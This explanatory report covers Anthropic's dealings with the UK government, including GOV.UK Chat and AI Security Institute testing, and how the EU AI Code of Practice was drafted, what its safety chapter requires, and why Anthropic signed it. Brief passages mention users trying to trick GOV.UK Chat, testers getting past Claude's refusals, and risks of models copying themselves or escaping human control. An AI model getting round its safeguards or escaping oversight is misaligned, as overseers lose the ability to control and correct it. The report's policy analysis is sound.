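DSIT had already pushed back its plans for a national service before Anthropic's selection. In March 2025 it was aiming for the 2026/27 financial year, but by August it was talking about late 2027. In November 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) announced tools to guide young people into jobs, apprenticeships and training. The tools have much the same purpose as Anthropic's pilot, but it is unclear whether the projects are connected.

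### Claude behind GOV.UK Chat

Anthropic also supplies the model for GOV.UK Chat, a separate tool that answers questions from published government guidance. GDS built it on OpenAI's technology, then moved it to Claude, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026).

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported that accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the tool answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the two figures apply to the same kinds of question, the tool answers about 79% of them accurately (0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79). An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS credited the gains to its own data scientists as well as to better models, and earlier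 versions had run on OpenAI's models, so the improvement can't be attributed to Claude alone.

Users made 508 attempts to trick the tool into giving inappropriate answers, and GDS reported that its safeguards stopped them all. AISI had succeeded in getting past Claude's refusals in 2024, but its testers were specialists attacking the model itself, whereas GDS had added its own protections and its users were members of the public.

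In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked how the government had assessed Anthropic's use of copyrighted works to train Claude before choosing the company. The minister, Lloyd (2025), acknowledged in *Electronic Government* that the issue mattered but did not describe any assessment. Lloyd said that officials chose models on performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards, and that civil servants were building GOV.UK Chat entirely in-house.

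GOV.UK Chat may be worth more to Anthropic than the jobseeker assistant. In March 2026 GDS planned to open it to every user of the GOV.UK app, and then to test it more widely on the website. GDS runs Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, so any payment presumably reaches Anthropic through Amazon. GDS did not give the cost. Anthropic could lose the business fairly easily, however, because GDS regularly reviews its choice of model and has already replaced one supplier.

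### Whether Anthropic got better terms than its rivals

By March 2026 the government had signed AI memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Narayan (2026), in *Government Departments*. The only clear difference between Anthropic and the others was that it signed first.

An MP asked whether ministers had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied with examples of work in progress, including Anthropic's development of the GOV.UK assistant and OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice, but did not mention any agreed deliverables. Without agreed targets, Parliament has little basis for judging whether the memoranda are working.

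Google DeepMind may have a fuller written agreement on AI risk research than Anthropic does. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has announced its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind, while Anthropic's agreement with DSIT covers AISI in a single clause. This difference is weak evidence of which company gives AISI better access in practice, because AISI was testing Claude before either memorandum existed.

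Anthropic's advantage over its rivals came mostly from what it did after signing. It won the contest for the assistant and replaced OpenAI in GOV.UK Chat, and it can now show other governments a national website that runs on its model. Its London office was also growing. By January 2026 the office employed AI researchers as well as sales and policy staff, and Anthropic's British customers included the advertising group WPP and the London Stock Exchange Group. Anthropic presented all this as part of a deepening commitment to the UK. It did not say how much of the growth came from the memorandum, and some would surely have happened without it.

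### The attempt to bring more of Anthropic to London

In spring 2026, British officials saw Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department as a chance to get the company to expand in the UK. According to Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 5 April that the government had drawn up proposals ranging from a bigger London office to a dual listing, which would let investors trade Anthropic's shares in London as well as on another exchange. DSIT and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

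City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* added that DSIT staff had written the proposals with support from the prime minister's office, and that officials planned to present them to Amodei during a visit in late May. It put Anthropic's value at $380 billion, which explains the appeal of a London listing.

Both outlets were repeating a Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people who knew of the plans. Their reports are decent evidence that Britain was trying to attract Anthropic, but they don't show that the company accepted anything.

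### One department as tester, customer and promoter

By then DSIT had several interests in Anthropic. AISI tested the company's models, GDS used them, and other DSIT officials hoped to bring more of its business to London. A harsh AISI report could embarrass a supplier to GOV.UK and annoy a potential investor. It might also put AISI's access to the models at risk.

Even without ordering AISI to change a finding, officials could delay a report or decide that a result was too sensitive to publish. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had done so out of caution or to favour Anthropic. There is no public evidence that DSIT softened AISI's work on Claude, but the arrangement made it hard to rule out.

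The roles may also help each other. A government that offers Claude to the public has a strong reason to find its flaws first, and it can draw on AISI's expertise to do so. Anthropic said that its work with AISI informed how it deployed Claude in the public sector. Narayan told Parliament that AISI's work had helped both Anthropic and OpenAI fix dozens of weaknesses before releasing their models. If that is right, the testing was useful, but it doesn't show whether AISI could have published a finding that DSIT would have preferred to keep quiet.

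The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 separated some of these roles, although the UK government gave other reasons for the change. GDS moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, so AISI no longer shares a department with the team that runs GOV.UK. But AISI's new home, the Cabinet Office, also took charge of AI adoption across the civil service, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is responsible for both overall strategy and using AI for growth. In September Jade Leung became both AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). That could give AISI's warnings more weight with ministers, but it also ties AISI more closely to people whose job is to promote AI.

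The sharpest public dispute over Anthropic's ties to the British state was about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. On 2 September 2026 it became public that he was joining Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described his new job as a global lobbying role. Clifford intended to keep the ARIA post, which Onwurah called a "clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan on 4 September. Two days later Clifford decided to step down from ARIA.

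The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help the company. The government added stricter terms for a handover period that ran to 6 November. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards.

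Onwurah had also asked whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve. McDonald did not say which conflicts would be, and Clifford himself chose to resign. McDonald asked officials to consider stronger rules on conflicts of interest, but the review covers the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so it would not directly apply to AISI.

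## 2024 to July 2025: how the EU Code was written and what it requires

The AI Act requires Anthropic to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its models. The Code of Practice supplies most of the practical detail that the Act leaves out, such as which tests to run and what to send to the AI Office. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, three months before the duties began to apply.

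### Three drafts and a missed deadline

The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to write the Code, and about 1,000 people took part in the discussions (Euronews, 2025). The participants came from AI developers, other businesses, universities, campaign groups and organisations of authors and publishers. The experts led four working groups. Nine of the experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, wrote the safety and security chapter, which matters most for Anthropic.

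Work on the Code began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants discussed each draft in their working groups and had two weeks to comment in writing. The first draft appeared in November, and the Commission received 354 written submissions on it. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. The safety chapter of the final version has ten commitments.

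The AI Office had planned to present the finished Code in April. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) noted that the legal deadline in May had also passed without one. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, about ten weeks after that deadline and 23 days before the duties took effect.

### How much influence the developers had

Companies that develop AI models could attend private workshops with the experts. The first took place in October 2024, before there was a draft. The European Commission held these workshops under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and promised to give all participants the minutes.

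*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, names Anthropic among the companies reportedly invited to the workshops. Nearly half of the companies listed were American. Sources told the investigators that the promised minutes never reached the other participants. Those participants had to submit questions in advance through an online platform and could not unmute themselves in meetings. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

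Google made the opposite complaint, that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. This was true of the large meetings, but the other complaint was about the private ones. There was a reasonable case for consulting the companies closely, since they knew most about how to test their models and would have to follow the rules. The same case could have justified an earlier workshop for the people the rules were meant to protect.

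The European Writers' Council also criticised the process, calling it flawed and favourable to the AI industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, walked out of the process. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reports that in June, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about consultants who had helped the Commission with the drafting and had business ties to Microsoft, Google and other developers. An expert on public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, and insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments.

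The companies' access grew as the deadline approached. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was meeting separately with a few leading American companies and had shown the latest text only to them. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were invited to see the final version on 2 July, eight days before it was published.

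The companies had leverage mainly because the Code was voluntary. A Code without big signatories would have embarrassed the Commission, so every developer could use its signature to bargain. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because it could give the Code general validity across the EU without any signatures, and companies that refused to sign would still have to comply with the Act.

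Some changes to the text suited the industry. In the third draft, the experts removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every company must examine, as Google and Microsoft had requested in identical wording. They also softened several copyright duties to "reasonable efforts". Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers from Google and Microsoft but cited none from Anthropic.

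*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called for making outside evaluation optional, removing harmful manipulation from the list of mandatory risks and dropping reports on near misses. It also objected to an early report on each model's risks, due four weeks after the company notified the Commission and often before training had finished. Nothing in the paper connects it to Anthropic. Comparing its requests with the final Code is one way to check how far the companies succeeded.

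The final Code does not require such an early report, and it requires data on near misses only when they are connected to an actual serious incident. It kept the provisions on outside evaluation and harmful manipulation. The industry therefore seems to have got some early disclosure requirements removed, but not the main duties.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic does not appear to have published comments on the drafts, so its part in these arguments is largely unknown. It stated its position most clearly in public after the final text appeared, when it announced that it intended to sign the Code. In that announcement, it supported requiring companies to document how they identify, assess and reduce risks, and wanted the public to be able to see their safety practices.

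Anthropic also asked for flexibility. It argued that the industry was still working out how to assess the risks in the Code, and that bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, should help set standards. It noted that it had revised its own safety policy several times as it learned more. This is a fair point about a new field, but flexibility can also make it easier for a company to weaken commitments that have become inconvenient.

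### Transparency and copyright

The transparency chapter covers the documentation that the Act requires for every general-purpose model. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, lists three measures: signatories keep the documentation up to date, provide relevant information from it, and protect its quality, integrity and security. They can use a standard Model Documentation Form. Little of this information has to be made public. CAIDP, a digital policy group that took part in the drafting, objected that the third draft required companies to disclose only their contact details.

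The copyright chapter helps providers meet the Act's requirement for a copyright policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories agree to write and apply such a policy, collect only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web, and respect signals by which rightsholders refuse the use of their work. They also agree to try to prevent their models from producing infringing copies and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints. The Code does not require a list of every protected work used in training, which authors wanted because they can hardly tell without one whether a company has respected their refusal.

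### The safety chapter: from written policy to release decision

Anthropic's most advanced models also fall under the Safety and Security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) overstated the Code's legal effect when it claimed that companies following it gain a "presumption of conformity" with the Act.

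A company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the framework must state which risks the company would accept and what protections it would add as models become more capable. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached. It must review the framework at least once a year and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

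For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks. Four are mandatory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company also has to look for other systemic risks, including threats to public health and fundamental rights. One example it must consider is discrimination, which counts as a systemic risk only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market.

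Next, the company analyses each risk. It gathers evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents, and runs tests. It also works out how harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity, either as a number or in a word such as "moderate". In the tests, evaluators must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the model's abilities. Where appropriate, they should have the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. AISI had wanted much the same conditions in 2024.

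The company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, with at least one level that the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin in case, for example, its tests missed something. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then repeat the assessment.

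### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

A company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of it. It must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their tests without permission.

The company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it has searched early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and must present no materially different danger. Anthropic could plausibly use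 this second exception for a small, cheap Claude model, but hardly for a new flagship.

The chapter does not require the evaluator to be European. The UK's AISI would probably qualify, so tests that Anthropic voluntarily allows it to run could help Anthropic meet its commitments under the Code. The AI Office would not necessarily see everything AISI found, because Anthropic has to pass on outside evaluators' reports only as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication.

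After release, the company must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can ask them to hold back their findings for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. The "similarly safe or safer" exception applies here too.

### Protecting the weights

The chapter requires Anthropic to guard against theft of its models' weights, which it had refused to give British officials in 2023. The company must plan for attacks by outside groups without state backing, hostile insiders and any other attackers it expects. The Code describes the outside group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

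The security measures the Code requires include encryption, background checks on staff, a register of every device that stores the model's weights, and isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. A company may substitute another measure if it achieves the same result. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

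### The Model Report

The Model Report is the main document the AI Office receives about a particular model. The company uses it to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the safeguards and their limits. It also broadly outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

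The report is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months. It must also update the report before releasing a change that seriously undermines the original reasoning.

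The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except for any that national security law requires. For Anthropic, that law could include American law. The public may see much less, because the company has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

When a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company can report later only in exceptional circumstances.

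| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A company must file a report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to do it.

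### An example: a new Claude model

Suppose Anthropic decides on 4 January 2027 to train a Claude model with well over 10^25 operations, and releases it in the EU on 1 June. On 10 June it learns that criminals have used the model in a serious cyber-attack, and it resolves the incident on 31 July. If Anthropic uses all the time allowed, ignoring public holidays, the AI Office receives the following.

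| Latest date in 2027 | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|
| 18 January | Notice under the Act that the model will pass the threshold |
| 22 February | The framework, if Anthropic approves a new one by 15 February, four weeks after the notice |
| 1 June | The Model Report, or an interim version |
| 15 June | First report on the cyber-attack |
| 22 June | The full Model Report, if Anthropic sent an interim version |
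| 13 July | Update on the cyber-attack |
| 29 September | Final report on the cyber-attack |
| 1 December | Updated Model Report, if this is still one of Anthropic's most capable models |

In practice Anthropic would already have a framework, so in February the AI Office might receive only an update or nothing. For more than four months before the release, the AI Office would know that a powerful model was coming, but the Code would not entitle it to any test results.

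### What the AI Office does not get

The Code gives the AI Office no general right to test a model before release. Anthropic can submit its Model Report on launch day and does not have to wait for officials to read it before releasing the model. The Act lets the Office demand access to investigate a particular concern, but not as a routine check on every new Claude. AISI, by contrast, had already tested two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

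The Code gives the AI Office a regular, written account of why a company thinks its model is safe enough, which AISI was never promised. The weakness of this approach is that the company decides what counts as safe enough. AI Frontiers contrasted this with American aviation rules, which require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Nobody yet knows how to write such a limit for AI, so some discretion was unavoidable, but two companies could reach opposite decisions about similar models and both follow the Code.

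AI Frontiers also criticised the Code for leaving out models that a company uses only internally. The Code does partly cover these models, because a company's framework must take account of models that it is developing or using. But the company must send the AI Office a Model Report only when it places a model on the market, so it could use a powerful unreleased model for months without sending one.

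Even a good report is of little use unless someone at the AI Office can assess it. In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit and much faster hiring. They cited AISI as the model because it had recruited experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though it had no regulation to enforce.

### What was new for Anthropic

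Anthropic already had much of this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public promise from 2023 not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the Code appeared, linked dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, provided for tests on models without their usual refusals and made a named officer responsible for the policy. If Anthropic could not meet the policy's conditions, it would restrict the model or pause training. An EU framework has the same basic elements, and Anthropic described the Code as building on its policy.

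Version 2.2 covered fewer risks than the Code, however. It set thresholds for only two areas, weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. The second overlaps with loss of control, since Anthropic promised to explain how it would handle models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic also promised to keep assessing the danger of cyber-attacks, but it set no threshold for them and allowed itself to run the tests after release. It left out persuasion because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. The Code required Anthropic to set measurable levels for cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation too, and to assess both before release.

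The Code made outside evaluation an obligation, though Anthropic already practised it. In Version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to seek advice from outside experts and to take outside test results into account when they were available. The annual independent review under that version checked whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures, not whether its conclusions about a model were right. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, has a section on external review of its risk reports, which brings the company closer to the Code on this point.

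The duty to report to a European authority was new. In 2025 Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections, and planned to share a sensitive list of dangerous capabilities with AI safety institutes. It made no comparable promise to the EU. Version 2.2 had internal procedures for emergencies but no deadlines for telling any government about harm a model had caused.

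The Code's security requirements went further than Anthropic's in two ways. Anthropic's basic standard, ASL-2, was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, while the Code requires protection against a team of ten professionals with €1 million. Anthropic's higher standard, ASL-3, covered organised criminals and terrorists but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a group that included employees with standing access to systems that process the model weights. The Code lists insiders with access to sensitive resources, such as senior researchers, among the threats that a company must plan for. Anthropic had widened its exclusion in May 2025, two months before the Code appeared. Its statement on the Code nevertheless cited that revision as an example of useful flexibility.

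The two documents also differ in how easily Anthropic can lower its standards. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Version 2.2 allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to release a dangerous model without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. A signatory to the Code can also revise its framework, but it must explain the change to the AI Office and keep the framework at least state of the art. The Code has no exception based on competitors' actions, and Anthropic may release a model only if it judges that model's own risks acceptable.

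## July 2025: Meta refuses the Code and Anthropic signs

After the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, developers had about three weeks to decide whether to sign it before the Act's duties took effect. Anthropic committed on 21 July, three days after Meta refused. Mistral and OpenAI had already committed, and most of the other large Western developers followed.

### Three weeks of decisions

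The French developer Mistral committed to the Code first, although it had recently been among the European companies asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. OpenAI became the second leading company to commit, on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on approval of the text by the AI Board, which represents the member states.

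The AI Office formally invited providers to sign the Code on 17 July. A signature signals a company's intent to follow the Code, and the signer must have authority to bind the company, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission wanted existing providers to sign before 1 August but set no final deadline.

Meta refused the next day. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that same Friday that his company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). Google and Anthropic had not yet taken a position.

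Anthropic announced on 21 July that it intended to sign the Code. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Mistral and OpenAI had done so earlier. Google came next, on 30 July, and accepted all three chapters despite reservations about copyright and innovation, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

Elon Musk's company xAI said on 31 July that it would sign one chapter of the Code, on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions over-reach and said other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (Shah, 2025, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*).

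On 1 August the Commission confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance and published the first list of signatories, which included Anthropic. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26, among them Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. It did not explain the lower number. Meta was still not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

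*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline. But the Commission offered signatories lighter scrutiny, which put some pressure on other companies to sign.

### Anthropic's stated reasons

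Anthropic said in its statement that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, values it had long supported. It named only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the four risks that the Code required signatories to assess. It did not mention cyber-attacks or harmful manipulation, where the Code required more of Anthropic than its own Responsible Scaling Policy did. It also did not mention copyright, the subject that troubled Google and xAI.

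Much of the statement was about economics. Anthropic cited an unnamed analysis suggesting that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* used a similar figure, €1.4 trillion a year by 2034. These estimates of what AI might be worth to Europe are of little use in judging the value of the Code. Anthropic connected the two by arguing that flexible safety standards can protect innovation and allow wider use of AI. Its examples of that use were drug discovery at Novo Nordisk, legal work at the software company Legora, and public access to the European Parliament's archives. All three organisations were using AI before the Code existed, so they are poor evidence that the Code would help.

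Anthropic's support was also conditional. It said the Act and the Code would bring these benefits "if thoughtfully implemented", and it wanted rules that could change with the technology. The Code partly provides for this, since the AI Office must review it at least every two years and the safety chapter recognises other methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. But flexible rules can leave a company unsure what it has to do, which was close to Meta's first complaint.

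### Testing Meta's objections

Kaplan said the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties" and included measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also shared the concern of 45 European companies that over-reach would "throttle" the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt businesses that build on them. The statement gave no examples of the uncertainties or measures, so readers can test those claims only by looking for examples in the Code.

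Refusing the Code may not reduce a company's uncertainty, because the company still has to obey the Act, which is vaguer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* pointed out that the Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't specify how.

Meta nevertheless had a point about the wording. The safety chapter, published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company to keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art", a standard that rises whenever a competitor finds a better method. The company must also give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access, but the chapter doesn't specify how many. Signatories also accept that the chapter's purpose should guide its interpretation, so the AI Office could argue that a company had followed the wording without fulfilling that purpose.

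Other uncertainties came from the Act or from the timetable. The experts who wrote the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, but warned that the Act's computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. When Meta refused, the Commission and member states had not yet approved the Code, a problem OpenAI had dealt with by making its commitment conditional. The Commission published guidelines on the Act the day Meta refused (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*), but they are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

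Staying outside the Code also brought uncertainties. In the guidelines, the Commission tells non-signatories to report their compliance measures to the AI Office. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, noted that the Commission had not specified a legal basis for this, except where it makes a request. Meta could reasonably object to this part of the guidelines, but it affects only companies that don't sign the Code.

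The complaint that the Code adds duties beyond the Act is better founded. The European Commission replied that the Code imposes no obligations because it is voluntary guidance on existing duties. That is legally correct, but it doesn't settle whether a signatory promises more than the Act requires.

The Code goes further than Article 55 of the AI Act in several places. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but does not require outsiders to take part. The Code normally requires independent evaluators, and their access can include a model's internal activations and its written reasoning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they must forecast when their models will pass the next level of risk.

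The copyright chapter also includes a commitment that the Act does not spell out. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025) explains that signatories commit to technical safeguards against infringing outputs. Like Meta, Google thought the Code went too far, complaining of "departures from EU copyright law", but it signed anyway.

Even so, "far beyond" is an exaggeration. Most of the safety chapter describes how to do what Article 55 already requires. For example, a fixed deadline for an incident report specifies what the Act means by "without undue delay". The Act also requires evaluation with state-of-the-art tools, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that good evaluation of a dangerous model involves outsiders.

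Meta could have based a more specific argument on its practice of releasing model weights for anyone to download. The Code requires safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them by further training, and it may require a company to withdraw a model whose risks become unacceptable. A developer can hardly withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. Other requirements are easier to meet for open models, because the duty to protect the weights ends once they are public, and a company can give evaluators access by publishing them. But Meta could not have avoided the main difficulty by refusing to sign, because the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk.

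Kaplan's warning about slower development is harder to assess because it was a prediction. The Commission offered to work with signatories to get their models to market without delay, but the preparation could still take time, particularly for a company that had not planned for outside evaluation. Google also worried about slower releases but accepted the Code.

### What a signature changes in law

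Signing the Code changed how Anthropic could show that it was meeting its duties under the Act, and how the AI Office would supervise the company, but the duties themselves stayed the same. The European Commission explained most of the differences in its answers to companies considering the Code.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Can rely on the Code | Must explain why its own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code |
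| Supervision | The AI Office focuses on whether the company follows the Code | The company may get more requests for information and for access to its models |
| Gaps in the first year | The AI Office assumes good faith and helps the company close them | No such assurance |
| Fines | The Commission takes the company's commitments under the Code into account | Same maximum, but no such commitments to take into account |

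The comparison with the Code, which the Commission calls a gap analysis, makes the Code matter even to companies that reject it. Meta can use other methods, but the AI Office will probably want to know why they are as good as the Code's. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described the Code as closer to a baseline for compliance than to a purely voluntary framework. That seems right, and it lends some support to Meta's complaint that a voluntary text was extending the law.

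The same law firm overstated the difference between signatories and other companies when it saw a possible two-tier system, with a year's protection for signatories and immediate legal risk for everyone else. The Commission could not yet fine anyone during that year. The good-faith assurance may have mattered more afterwards, because non-signatories had no such promise if the Commission later reviewed their first year.

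Signatories also have closer contact with their regulator. They set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to agree on how to apply the Code consistently. Anthropic can use it to explain practical problems and hear how officials read an unclear clause. This could help both sides, but it also gives companies a regular chance to argue for easier interpretations.

Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice* reported that signing can give companies more legal protection against accusations of breaching the Act. The protection is limited, because the Commission keeps all its powers over a signatory, including fines. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces the Act's rule on fines for these models, requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets the amount, but this helps only a company that already faces a fine. Signing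 also would not stop an author from suing Anthropic for copyright infringement, because it concerns compliance with the AI Act.

A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, and when the Code changes, each company decides whether to sign the new version. If Anthropic left, it would lose the advantages in the table but would still have to comply with the Act. A company that signs only part of the Code, as xAI did, has to show compliance by other means for the chapters it rejects.

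### Why Anthropic signed

Anthropic said it signed on principle, and its record partly supports this, since its safety policy predated the AI Act. But OpenAI also cited transparency, accountability and safety when it committed to the Code, so such statements are weak evidence of how the two companies differed. A decision against its own interests, such as defending demanding provisions during the drafting, would be better evidence of principle, but Anthropic's part in those arguments is largely unknown.

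There is better evidence that signing required little extra work from Anthropic. The company could build on its existing policy, whereas AI Frontiers noted that several companies had yet to release any safety framework. Signing still meant new work, but much of it would have been hard to avoid, because the Act applied anyway and Anthropic would have had to justify a different approach if it had refused.

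Cost can't be the whole explanation, since Meta had published a safety framework in February 2025 and still refused. The companies may have judged the politics differently. President Trump had called the EU's rules "a form of taxation" in April, and Engadget suggested that an ally in the White House might have encouraged Meta to resist. That is speculation about Meta's motives, but it suggests that signing carried some political risk for an American company, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted.

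Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) offered a more general explanation: many companies protested but preferred signing to risking non-compliance or damage to their reputations. This fits Google particularly well, because it agreed to sign and listed its objections in the same statement. It probably applies to Anthropic too, although Anthropic expressed more enthusiasm and fewer complaints.

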